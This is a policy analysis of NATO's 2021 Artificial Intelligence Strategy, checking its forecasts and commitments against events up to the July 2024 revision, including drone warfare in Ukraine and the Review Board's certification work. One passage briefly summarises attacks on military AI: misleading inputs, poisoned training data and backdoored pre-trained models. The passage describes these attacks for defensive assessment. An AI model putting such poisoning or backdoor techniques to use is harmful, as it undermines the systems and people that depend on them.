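# NATO's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy: what it expected and how far it held

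## What NATO adopted in October 2021 and what it expected

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that had 30 member states, called Allies, in 2021. According to NATO (2021), the Allies' defence ministers agreed to the alliance's first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) on 21 October 2021. The ministers wanted Allied forces to adopt AI faster, in systems that could work together, and committed to six Principles of Responsible Use, including lawfulness and bias mitigation.

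NATO published a short summary of the strategy on 22 October 2021 but did not release the full text. NATO (2024) released a revised strategy on 10 July 2024 that took account of newer technology such as generative AI, which produces text, code, images or audio. In the less than three years between the two documents, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date of the revision is therefore a reasonable point at which to assess how well the expectations of 2021 had held.

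### How NATO decides, and for whom

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus, without voting, in the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, and in every committee below it. NATO says that governments consult until they reach a decision all of them accept, and that they sometimes agree to disagree. Much of the AI strategy's wording is general, as wording that thirty governments can accept tends to be.

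The Allies also keep their own armed forces and decide what those forces buy. NATO itself has only its headquarters, commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise, and a few shared assets such as a fleet of radar aircraft. A NATO strategy can direct the Enterprise fairly closely, but for national forces it is a political promise that each government may or may not carry out. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on interviews with senior NATO officials, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) count this among the alliance's main difficulties with new technology, because NATO relies on national authorities to monitor compliance with its codes of conduct and certifications.

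The AI strategy refers repeatedly to NATO's three core tasks. The first is collective defence, which means that Allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The second is crisis management, which covers operations such as the one in Afghanistan that ended in August 2021. The third is cooperative security, which covers work with partner countries and on matters such as arms control.

### From the 2019 road map to the ministers' meeting

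NATO wrote little about new technology in its high-level documents for most of the 2010s. Herzog and Kunertova found only one passing reference to emerging technologies in the 2010 Strategic Concept, the document in which Allies set out NATO's purpose and tasks.

In London in December 2019, Allied leaders agreed a road map for what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* lists the road map's seven areas as data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. Herzog and Kunertova criticize this list because NATO's own research network, the Science and Technology Organization, took no part in drafting it, and because they think data, autonomy and space are not really technologies.

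By November 2020 NATO officials were explaining in public what an AI policy might contain. In NATO Review, the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit described adopting AI and using it responsibly as parts of the same work (NATO, 2020). The article used governability as an example. If a force must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, engineers have to design and test for that, and their work makes the principle more precise. This reasoning helps explain why ministers later put rules and adoption into one document, though it does not settle what should happen when testing slows adoption.

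In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed a general technology strategy called "Foster and Protect". Allies would encourage dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses. They would also defend themselves against hostile use of these technologies and protect their own innovators from interference. By Herzog and Kunertova's account, roughly a quarter of NATO's personnel were involved in drawing up and carrying out the strategy, and delegations from small countries learned much of the subject on the job.

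At the Brussels summit on 14 June 2021, NATO leaders agreed to launch the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which supports start-ups, and to set up a NATO Innovation Fund for Allies that wished to join (NATO, *Brussels Summit Communiqué*, 2021). In July, NATO reported that it was finalising the AI strategy and that principles of responsible use would be at its core. The ministers approved the strategy in October, together with NATO's first policy on the use of data.

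### The reasons officials gave

At a press conference just before the ministers met, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, spoke of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies, from artificial intelligence to autonomous systems". He did not name the regimes in that sentence, but his deputy, Mircea Geoană, had already named Russia and China in *NATO Gearing Up to Keep the Edge* (2021). Geoană cited President Xi's aims of leading the world in AI by 2030 and having the most technologically advanced armed forces by 2050. He argued from those aims and China's recent record, and did not point to any particular AI system in Chinese or Russian service.

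Besides rivalry, Geoană cited the fact that companies, universities and start-ups now often lead in technologies that armed forces and large defence firms used to drive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told a webinar on 7 December 2021 that governments had come late to AI, so regulation had followed "the broad use and misuse of technology". He said governments now needed to be involved from the start.

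Van Weel accepted that military AI needs rules but warned against adopting so many that Allies could no longer defend themselves. He gave the example of a swarm of AI-controlled drones attacking a city or its water supply, which he thought only AI could counter. At the same webinar, he said that principles have to be verifiable and described plans for test centres where Allies could check AI against common standards. The two positions are compatible only if the checks are quick and the standards exist, and neither condition had been met in December 2021.

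Publicity was part of the plan. Van Weel, who admitted that NATO is "not known" for publishing much, wanted to reduce public distrust of military AI. Three days after the summary came out, NATO Review ran an article called *An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO*, which the NATO Library lists among its readings on AI.

### The four aims and the layout of the summary

The public summary has eighteen short paragraphs. In it NATO gives the strategy four aims:

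1. to provide a basis on which NATO and the Allies can lead by example and encourage responsible use of AI in defence;
2. to speed up the adoption of AI and make it a normal part of developing and delivering military capabilities, while improving interoperability, the ability of different Allies' forces and systems to work together;
3. to protect and monitor Allied AI and the ability to innovate, which includes putting the principles into practice;
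4. to identify and guard against threats from malicious use of AI by states and others.

The AI Strategy's aims follow the February strategy's division between fostering and protecting. The second aim is about fostering, and the third and fourth are mostly about protecting.

The summary opens with context and aims, followed by sections on the principles, safe and responsible use, interference with Allied AI, and standards. It has no section on adoption, even though adoption is one of the four aims and Stoltenberg had put it first, naming data analysis, imagery, and cyber defence as areas for AI. A few of the opening paragraphs discuss adoption, mentioning use cases, skilled staff, secure data infrastructure, and cooperation with companies and universities.

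NATO expects to use AI at the "enterprise, mission support and operational levels", terms from a 2019 report by the think tank RAND that the 2020 NATO Review article had taken up. Enterprise AI runs in tightly controlled settings such as finance or personnel management, where a failure does little immediate harm. Operational AI, such as the control software of an unmanned vehicle, runs in much less controlled conditions, and its failure can kill. Mission support, which includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence work, lies between the two. The range matters for judging the strategy because an office assistant at headquarters and a targeting system at the front would both count as AI adoption, and the first is far easier to achieve.

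### What is not public

Within weeks of the strategy's adoption, Kaushik (2021) pointed out in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that only the summary was available. Kaushik asked what phrases such as "appropriate levels" of judgment and "appropriately understandable" would mean in practice, and noted that the summary does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, the most disputed use of military AI.

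In its 2024 summary of the revised strategy, NATO described the 2021 original as having "four Aims and six Outcomes", but the public summary from 2021 contains only the aims and no list of outcomes. The revised strategy has nine outcomes, which NATO describes as updated versions of the old ones with new ones added. They include AI use cases for the NATO Enterprise, measurable steps to integrate AI through NATO's defence planning, a trained workforce, and facilities for testing. Some of these probably come from the original six, but NATO has not indicated which. The most concrete expectations of 2021, especially on adoption, may well be in the unpublished part of the strategy.

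The summary also has no dates, budgets or numerical targets. Officials gave some figures elsewhere for the bodies around the strategy. Geoană expected DIANA to be fully operational by 2025, and Stoltenberg expected the Innovation Fund to invest €1 billion. For AI itself, NATO published no number of systems, share of spending or deadline to measure progress against.

### Ten statements to check

Some sentences in the summary are nonetheless specific enough to compare with later events. The verb is usually the best guide to what kind of claim each one makes. "Will" can introduce a prediction about the world or a promise about NATO's own conduct. Claims with "may" or "could" are weaker and, read literally, nearly impossible to refute, so a useful test has to be whether the thing happened. "Should" expresses what NATO thought desirable without promising it.

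| Statement in the 2021 summary | Verb | Kind | What would count as having held by 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the speed of the threats NATO faces | will | Forecast | Documented hostile operations in which AI made attackers faster |
| AI affects the full spectrum of NATO's activities | will likely | Forecast | AI in use or on trial in support of all three core tasks |
| Hostile actors try to exploit defects in Allied AI | will likely | Forecast | A real attempt against an Ally's or NATO's AI system, beyond laboratory demonstrations |
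| Hostile actors use disinformation to create distrust of military AI | may | Forecast | A documented campaign with that message; AI-made disinformation on other subjects is not enough |
| NATO puts its principles into practice | will | Commitment | A working procedure that AI projects use, beyond a plan to write one |
| NATO assesses risks or impacts before deploying AI | will | Commitment | A method for such assessments and evidence of its use before deployment |
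| NATO and Allies hold regular high-level dialogues with technology companies | will | Commitment | A recurring series of meetings at political level with AI on the agenda |
| NATO integrates AI in an interoperable way | aims to | Hope | AI systems of several Allies working together in exercises or operations |
| National test centres under DIANA support NATO's work on AI | could | Hope | Centres open and testing AI for NATO or Allies |
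| Allies and NATO develop security certification requirements for AI | should | Hope | Agreed requirements in force, at least for some systems |

Each expectation gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if public evidence shows that it happened by 10 July 2024, on roughly the scale its wording implies. It *partly held* if only some of it happened, for example if NATO had a draft but no finished tool, or if only a few Allies acted when the wording covers all of them. It *did not hold* if the evidence points the other way, or if success would have left public traces and there are none. It *cannot be judged from public evidence* if it could have either happened or failed to happen without leaving public traces.

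The last two are easy to confuse because so much in this field is secret. An attack on a classified AI system might never become public, so the lack of public reports proves little. But companies have to know about a certification procedure to follow it, so the lack of public information about one suggests that NATO has not created it. How much a failure matters also depends on the kind of statement NATO made. NATO was too hopeful if test centres that "could" help did not, but it broke a commitment if it deployed AI without the assessments that it "will" conduct.

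## How AI was expected to change the threats to NATO

NATO warned at the start of the strategy's public summary that AI "will also escalate the speed of the threats we face". Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months later, and the war became the main source of public evidence on what AI does in combat. That evidence is indirect, since Russia is not fighting NATO there and most of the published detail concerns Ukrainian weapons.

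### Faster threats

AI entered the war mainly through small drones. A pilot steers such a drone by video link, which enemy jamming can cut during the final approach. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and image-recognition software steers the drone to it if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent likened the software to the focus tracking in a digital camera. In autumn 2023 Russia said it had fielded a version of the Lancet with this capability, and Ukraine said the same of its Saker Scout.

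In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, a report for NATO's Science and Technology Organization, Reding and Eaton (2020) wrote that opponents might use AI through every stage of an attack, either to decide faster or because they had lost communications. They expected opponents to do this more readily because opponents had fewer legal and ethical limits. In Ukraine, jamming was enough to lead both attackers and defenders to automate a weapon's final approach to its target.

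The first results were poor. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported in early 2024 that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable impact after more than four months at the front. The journalist David Hambling noticed that about two weeks of new Lancet videos lacked the usual "target locked" message, and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the software. Three drone specialists thought he was probably right, though one doubted that anyone could confirm it. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, one of the three, said both armies preferred to buy cheap drones in large numbers and count on some getting through. Onboard AI has to compete on price with these drones, many of which volunteers were assembling on kitchen tables.

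Later figures for AI drones are better, but the number of these drones is still small. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by a Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a mission could need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study relies on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting good results. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while its industry built nearly two million drones of all kinds, so roughly one in 200 had the technology. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still found in June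 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

Faster strikes are not in themselves evidence of AI, because the clearest gain in speed came from ordinary software. Ukrainian gunners enter a target's coordinates into an app called Kropyva, which passes them to the nearest available battery with the aiming already calculated. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* credits Kropyva with cutting the time from order to strike by up to a factor of ten, and says 90 to 95% of Ukrainian artillery units use it. Volunteers developed it in 2014 without machine learning. Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and scouts in one shared picture, began similarly in 2016 and gained AI features only later.

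Russia did become faster in one respect. Ukrainian executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology and now sometimes needed two or three days, but they did not attribute this to AI. On cyber operations, NATO's David van Weel told reporters in November 2023 that Russia was still attacking Ukrainian data centres and energy infrastructure and that NATO would need AI to defend itself. The defence news site C4ISRNET reported examples from the briefing, but none was an attack that AI had made faster.

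By July 2024 the forecast had held only in small part. Russia had used AI-guided weapons in combat, including the Lancet and, according to Herzog and Kunertova, the KUB-BLA drone, which relies on algorithms to identify targets. But nobody had shown publicly that these weapons made Russian attacks faster. Later evidence suggests that the forecast was right but early. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, cites a Ukrainian specialist who says new variants of Russia's Geran and Molniya strike drones recognise targets and guide themselves to impact.

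### Effects on everything NATO does

NATO also expected AI to affect all its activities in support of its three core tasks. There is reasonable evidence of this for collective defence. C4ISRNET reported in 2023 that the alliance was using AI to find weaknesses in networks and spot unusual access to data. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023), the successor to the 2020 report, says that NATO's research groups were working on AI for radar, combining sensors and automating parts of intelligence work.

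The best example for cooperative security is Delta, which Ukraine, a partner country, has tested in NATO exercises. The evidence is weakest for crisis management. The 2023 list of research projects includes one on managing refugee flows, but its title mentions modelling and simulation, not AI. The forecast partly held, but it was easy to meet, since a research project can count as an effect without changing any operation. In May 2024, *How Large Language Models are Transforming Modern Warfare* (Chochtoulas, 2024) still described the military potential of systems like ChatGPT as underexplored.

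### Attacks on Allied AI

According to the summary, some states and other actors "will likely seek to exploit defects or limitations" in Allied AI. In 2020, Reding and Eaton described two ways to do this. An attacker can make small changes to a system's input so that it mistakes one object for another, or "poison" the system by slipping false examples into its training data. In 2023, Reding and colleagues added a third, in which developers download a free, ready-trained model that contains a hidden backdoor.

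There appears to be no publicly documented case of such an attack on NATO's or an Ally's military AI before July 2024. The revised strategy names no incident under its heading on adversarial interference.

The closest evidence comes from Ukraine, where other kinds of deception are routine. Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers, regularly fool Russian drone operators, and Breaking Defense reported that machine vision was even easier to fool than people. But CSIS found in 2025 that AI software could detect decoys and camouflage that fool people, provided developers kept retraining it on new battlefield data. Both findings may have been right at the time, because each side changes its decoys as the other improves its software. This forecast cannot be judged from public evidence, because neither finding concerns an attack on an Ally and such an attack might stay secret.

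### Distrust of military AI, and deepfakes

In 2021, NATO thought hostile actors might spread disinformation in Allied countries to create "public distrust of the military use of AI", and said Allies would respond with strategic communications where appropriate. The strategy's public summary has no forecast about disinformation made with AI.

The threat that appeared was disinformation made with AI. In March 2022 hackers placed a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person, on a Ukrainian news channel's website. In the video, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky publicly rejected it the same day. The video does not count towards the 2021 forecast because it had nothing to do with how armies use AI.

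There appears to be no documented campaign before July 2024 with the message NATO expected. Such a campaign has to reach the public to work, so it would probably have left traces, and on that basis the forecast did not hold. Some people in the industry did distrust military AI, but they said so openly and for their own reasons. Herzog and Kunertova recount that in October 2022 a group of robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponize their products, which prompted NATO officials to think about the alliance's reputation in the private sector.

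Nineteen months before the strategy, Reding and Eaton had warned NATO that deepfakes, combined with automated social media accounts, would greatly increase the scale and effectiveness of hybrid attacks, which mix military and non-military means. But experts played down the threat at an online discussion held in May 2020 by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE), a research centre in Riga. According to Biometric Update's *NATO gets soothing message about deepfakes, but…*, they argued that no such attack had happened yet, detection would keep pace, and people would not be fooled. The first reason no longer held after the Zelensky video. The video's failure is consistent with the third, but it is weak evidence about better fakes, because it was a single clumsy one that its well-known subject could quickly deny.

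NATO corrected the omission in its revised strategy. It wrote that disinformation and "AI-enabled information operations" might affect elections, divide the Allies, demoralise societies and armed forces in wartime, and lower trust in institutions. It also mentioned the use of gendered narratives as a weapon and gender-based violence carried out through technology. The passage on demoralising armed forces fits the Zelensky video well. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found the treatment more detailed and more dire than in 2021, but noted that NATO put even more emphasis on the benefits of generative AI, which it wanted to use "as soon as possible".

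### Companies and universities in the lead

The summary also refers to "the leading role of the civil private sector and academia in AI development". NATO presented this as a fact and based its plans for cooperation on it, so it matters whether this remained true.

This expectation clearly held for companies. A private firm released ChatGPT, and private companies and volunteers led the early work on military AI in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government then concentrated on adopting commercial technology because, CSIS reports, officials recognised that companies developed it much faster and better than the state could. Herzog and Kunertova describe a similar dependence among large Western defence firms, which often work with IT companies on AI because they cannot attract enough programmers.

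There is less evidence that universities are leading AI development. Ukrainian universities opened 106 specialised programmes in AI and machine learning, but these train the workforce.

Civilian leadership also has a disadvantage for NATO that the summary omits. In their chapter on data, Reding and Eaton expected adversaries to have access to much of the same data and commercial tools as the Allies. For example, Ukrainian engineers build on free computer-vision software that Russian engineers can also download.

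### What the 2021 summary left out

By 2024 NATO had added several subjects to its account of the strategic context. The most important was generative AI, which the public summary of 2021 does not mention. Generative AI is closely related to foundation or frontier models, which developers train on very broad data and which can then do many different tasks. The revised strategy contrasts these models with narrow AI built for one purpose, and says the two carry different risks and involve different actors.

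NATO also listed the computing power that large models need, the energy it consumes, and a possible shortage of good public training data as issues that merited its attention. Developers of these models draw heavily on public text and images, and may need good new material faster than it becomes available.

By 2021, NATO's scientists had warned about fake video and audio, but they had not foreseen how quickly general-purpose models would improve. In March 2020, Reding and Eaton saw early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and passed on other authors' concerns about another "AI winter", a period of slow progress and disappointment. Within three months, OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks without special training for each. NATO staff had more than a year to notice it before ministers met in October 2021. NATO StratCom COE later put GPT-3 on its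 timeline of milestones for the automated production of disinformation.

In the 2020 report, Reding and Eaton worried mainly about having too much data. They expected the world to produce 44 trillion gigabytes that year, with output growing by about 60% annually, and wondered how anyone would make sense of it. They also saw AI's need for large, carefully prepared training sets as a weakness. A military can have both problems, with far more sensor recordings than its analysts can watch but too little good training material. Reding and colleagues noted in 2023 that military AI lacks specific datasets. War can supply them, at least to those fighting it. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a Ukrainian non-profit that collects video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews.

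The 2023 report shows that AI was hard to forecast even after ChatGPT. It acknowledged that AI had evolved "in surprising directions" and used an image generator for many of its illustrations, yet it saw a weak signal of an AI winter in five to ten years. It also repeated the 2020 warning about deepfakes almost word for word. In 2020, NATO's scientists expected advanced algorithms to mature by 2030, while the 2023 report gave 2035 or later for "advanced AI". The category and its name had both changed, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the later estimate was no more optimistic. Ministers in 2021 could hardly have forecast better than NATO's specialists did in 2023. The strategy's omission of AI-made disinformation is harder to excuse, unless the unpublished part dealt with it.

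### Does AI create new kinds of vulnerability?

The scientists wrote in both 2020 and 2023 that relying too much on AI would introduce significant new vulnerabilities. Kunertova (2026), writing well after the revision, is more cautious. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences change, however, because once operations depend on data or models, interference with them could affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act.

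The experts consulted for the study thought the most likely attacks were blinding the sensors on reconnaissance craft, feeding algorithms confusing information, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Most of these are old methods used against a new target, which supports Kunertova's argument. However, the list is based on expert judgement rather than a count of real incidents.

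The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. People fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise, and faster systems leave them less time to think. Kunertova adds that complex systems also fail by accident, which makes foreign interference hard to tell from a malfunction. If so, an Allied force might not recognise an attack on its own AI.

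According to the summary of NATO's 2021 strategy, AI could create vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In the 2026 study, Kunertova is at least as concerned about AI's own dependence on infrastructure, such as power and cooling for data centres and the supply of specialised chips.

European Allies also depend on the United States. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argued in November that Washington had set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in its competition with China. It urged European Allies to become able to use AI, especially the most advanced models, in defence without American help.

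## The six Principles of Responsible Use and how they were put into practice

In 2021, NATO and the Allies committed themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use for every AI application they develop or consider for deployment, from office software to weapons, at every stage of its life. Whether they kept this commitment depended on their own conduct, whereas the forecasts about threats depended mostly on their adversaries. The principles do not change existing national and international obligations. NATO called them a baseline and noted that some Allies already had their own principles.

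The United States was one of those Allies. Its Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO's list is close to the American one. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, summarises the American principles.

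| NATO principle | What it requires | Nearest US principle | What NATO leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | None | What happens when Allies' legal obligations differ |
| Responsibility and accountability | Judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Responsible | How much judgment is enough, and which person answers for a mistake |
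| Explainability and traceability | Applications that people can understand, and whose sources and procedures they can review | Traceable | How much understanding is enough, and for whom |
| Reliability | A well-defined use case, with testing of safety, security and robustness within it | Reliable | The pass mark |
| Governability | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a misbehaving system | Governable | How closely a person must supervise |
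| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, including in data sets | Equitable | How much bias may remain |

NATO's main addition to the American version is lawfulness. The Allies have not all accepted the same treaties, which is probably why the principle includes the words "as applicable". A smaller difference is in traceability. In the American version, technical experts must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, while NATO wants the application itself to be "appropriately understandable". An army could partly meet the American requirement by training its engineers, but meeting NATO's depends more on how developers design the software.

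The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in three of the six principles. This wording lets one set of rules cover both a payroll program and a missile, which need different degrees of supervision, but it also lets two Allies follow the same principle in quite different ways. None of the principles bans a weapon or a particular use of AI, so an Ally could field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval and still maintain that it met all six.

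### The principles applied to reconnaissance images

Suppose an Ally's drone photographs a road, and software marks each military vehicle it finds with a confidence score. An analyst checks the marked images and passes some to a commander, who may order a strike. The example is invented, but NATO (2022) listed imagery analysis among the areas where it was piloting AI that October.

International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property, so they may not strike a vehicle marked by software without trying to verify what it is. The lawfulness principle rules this out too, but it sets no acceptable error rate for the software, even though a truck carrying ammunition can look the same from above as one carrying flour.

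If the strike hit the wrong vehicle, the Ally could not blame the software, because responsibility has to lie with people. But the analyst, the commander, the developer and the official who accepted the software could each blame one of the others, and NATO does not specify who is responsible for what. It also gives no guidance on how long the analyst should spend on each vehicle. If the software marked 500 vehicles an hour, a single analyst would have about seven seconds for each, and people could disagree about whether that allows "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

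Traceability has more definite consequences. The Ally would need to keep records of the training data, the software version and who confirmed each detection, because reviewers could not otherwise work out what went wrong.

Explainability is harder to define. Anneken and colleagues imagine a submarine crew whose software cannot classify a boat in the periscope image as military or civilian. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result, shows that the software gave too much weight to a harpoon on a fishing boat, and the crew can then correct the mistake. The scenario is illustrated with mock-up screens and was not a trial, and they accept that such methods make a system only partly transparent. Under NATO's wording, Allies could disagree about whether the heat map is a sufficient explanation.

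Reliability probably matters most in practice in this example. The Ally has to define what the software is for and test it for that purpose. If testers used only summer images of open country, the Ally would need new tests before relying on the software in a snow-covered forest. Estimating traffic on a road and finding targets for artillery would also be separate use cases, because an error rate that is harmless in the first could kill people in the second. NATO sets no acceptable error rate for either use and refers to existing NATO and national certification procedures.

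The governability principle is easy to meet if the software only marks images, because the analyst can switch it off and work unaided. But someone must still have the skill to do so, and someone must notice the fault, for instance by regularly checking images in which the software found nothing. The principle is harder to apply if the Ally connects the software to a weapon, because "appropriate human-machine interaction" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person watches and can interrupt. Anneken and colleagues go further than NATO's principle and conclude that in military applications the human should remain the final and sole decision-maker.

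NATO wrote mainly about bias based on individual traits such as gender or ethnicity, which vehicles do not have, but the principle also covers bias in data sets. If most pickup trucks in the training images belonged to fighters, the software would tend to mark farmers' pickups as military, endangering people in farming regions. The Ally would have to take "proactive steps" to find and reduce this bias, but it would comply by taking them, however much bias remained.

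### The Review Board

NATO needed to turn this general wording into procedures. On 13 October 2022, almost a year after approving the strategy, defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each Ally nominates one member with AI expertise in a field such as engineering, law or philosophy. Members may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society. According to NATO (2023), the early board also had representatives from Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance.

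The board's terms of reference give it three functions: to create practical toolkits, to guide their use in the NATO Enterprise, and to support Allies that want to use them. People who lead AI projects in the Enterprise periodically assess their own work against the six principles. The Enterprise must also comply with the board's certification standard "once issued". All of this is voluntary for Allies, so a national army that bought the image software would not have to follow the standard, even though a NATO agency that bought the same product would. Since nearly all forces are national, compliance is voluntary for most of the alliance's military AI.

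Self-assessment has a weakness because project leaders usually want their projects to continue. The board can advise them, but none of its three functions includes the power to stop a project. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, described a somewhat stronger role in an interview in the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, saying that the board sets limits as well as giving guidance. He may have meant limits that the board recommends.

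NATO also told the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is sensible in one respect, since Allies can ignore a toolkit they find burdensome, but it also gives the board a reason to keep its demands light.

### The certification standard due in 2023

The board's first task was to write a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. NATO planned a process standard, which sets out the steps a project team should follow rather than how well the finished product must perform. The board started work on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected it to finish by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability, which also have the clearest practical consequences in the reconnaissance example.

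NATO seems to have widened the intended audience. In October 2022, it described the board as governing AI and data across the NATO Enterprise. Four months later, it expected the standard to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance". NATO would have needed to publish the standard, or at least circulate it widely, for companies to use it.

On 28 November 2023, NATO's David van Weel still expected the certification standard by the end of the year, C4ISRNET reported. Slides from a NATO adviser on data and AI, dated 23 May 2024, list the board's creation among NATO's policy milestones, but not a completed standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) describes the board's work as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits.

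In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO hoped for "a growing range" of standards, assessment templates and review processes, which suggests that it already had some tools. But it wrote that it still had to develop a baseline recommendation of best practices for testing and certifying AI.

One source appears to contradict this. Herzog and Kunertova wrote in spring 2024 that a "NATO Responsible AI User certification" now backed the strategy. But in the same article they also say that NATO set up the board to begin working on a certification standard, and they conducted their interviews in March 2023, a month after that work started. The name they give may be a garbled form of "user-friendly Responsible AI certification standard", the phrase in NATO's announcements. Their remark is therefore weak evidence that NATO had finished a certification standard.

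There appears to be no public record that NATO ever issued the standard. NATO's detailed timeline of its technology policy, updated on 30 November 2026, long after the revision, lists the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion. NATO may have an internal version, but that would not help the companies the standard was meant for.

The commitment to put the principles into practice *partly held* by July 2024. NATO had a board, a system of self-assessment and probably some early tools, but it had not published the procedure that the board was supposed to produce first.

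### Security certification, risk assessments and technical standards

NATO also wrote in 2021 that it and the Allies should develop security certification requirements for AI. These would cover whether an attacker could break or mislead a system, whereas the board's standard covers whether a project follows the principles. NATO suggested special frameworks for analysing threats, and security audits that would "stress-test" AI. In the reconnaissance example, an auditor might try to hide a tank from the software with a painted pattern.

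There is no public sign of agreed requirements by July 2024. In the revised strategy, NATO wrote that it needed to better understand which testers, AI safety bodies and certification services were available, and how mature they were. An organisation with working requirements would probably have known this already. Breaking Defense noted that NATO had expanded its brief 2021 suggestions about testing into much more detailed and directive ones, but these were still instructions for future work, some of it to be done in test centres affiliated with DIANA. The hope for security certification *did not hold* as of the revision, although individual Allies may have had their own requirements.

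NATO's promise to "conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI is harder to check. It covers NATO but not the Allies. The periodic self-assessments are related, but a project leader can confirm that a project follows the six principles without working out who might be harmed if it fails. Nguyen lists requests for assessments of AI applications among the things NATO was doing or encouraging in 2024, but doesn't describe a method or a completed assessment.

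NATO was already piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis when ministers agreed to establish the board. Either it had another way of assessing these projects, or it did not count pilots as deployment, or it went ahead without assessments. We cannot judge from public evidence whether NATO met this commitment, because it could have carried out assessments without publishing them.

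NATO promised to work with international bodies that set AI standards in order to keep military and civilian standards consistent. Consistency matters because armed forces buy much of their AI from civilian companies, which would rather not build to two sets of rules. The board's terms of reference call for contact with civilian initiatives on responsible AI, and the revised strategy calls for a larger NATO contribution to norms and standards. Neither document names a standards body or a joint standard. Herzog and Kunertova report that testing and early use of new technology had led to new NATO standardization agreements in areas such as aerial and ground robotics. These agreements are among Allies and do not show that NATO had worked with civilian bodies.

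### Rules without enforcement

Even with a finished certification standard, NATO would have depended on national authorities to check compliance. Herzog and Kunertova see two risks in publishing ethical codes that NATO cannot enforce. NATO may give up some military advantage, since Russia and China are unlikely to accept similar constraints. And if some Allies ignore the principles, NATO as a whole loses credibility.

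The reconnaissance example suggests that the principles forbid very little that a competent army would want to do. They mainly require testing, records and a way to stop a faulty system, and an army that skips these may find out in combat that its software does not work. The main drawback of the principles is the time it takes to comply. If certification took a year and an opponent updated its software every few weeks, the delay could matter a great deal. But there appears to be no public example of an Allied system that the principles delayed.

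The loss of credibility is a more serious risk, because the benefits NATO hopes for, such as the trust of private firms, depend on others believing in the principles. Herzog and Kunertova describe a widespread view among civilian researchers that defence research is unethical, and see the principles as a way for NATO to present itself as a trustworthy partner. By April 2024, NATO had published four such sets of principles, including ones on autonomous systems and quantum technologies.

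There is little evidence that the principles reassured companies. A year after NATO adopted them, robotics companies pledged not to weaponize their products. The pledge does not prove that the principles failed, since companies may make such a decision for many reasons. But principles that do not ban any weapons will do little to reassure a company that objects to weapons as such.

The stronger argument for a shared baseline is interoperability. Suppose one Ally's software finds a column of vehicles and another Ally's artillery fires at it. The second Ally is relying on tests it did not conduct. If both follow the same rules for testing and keeping records, the second Ally can check whether the tests covered this terrain and this type of vehicle. Otherwise it has to repeat the tests or trust the results. The GLOBSEC US Foundation similarly argues that "responsibility by design" could give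 NATO and the EU a common baseline and keep their defence AI from diverging.

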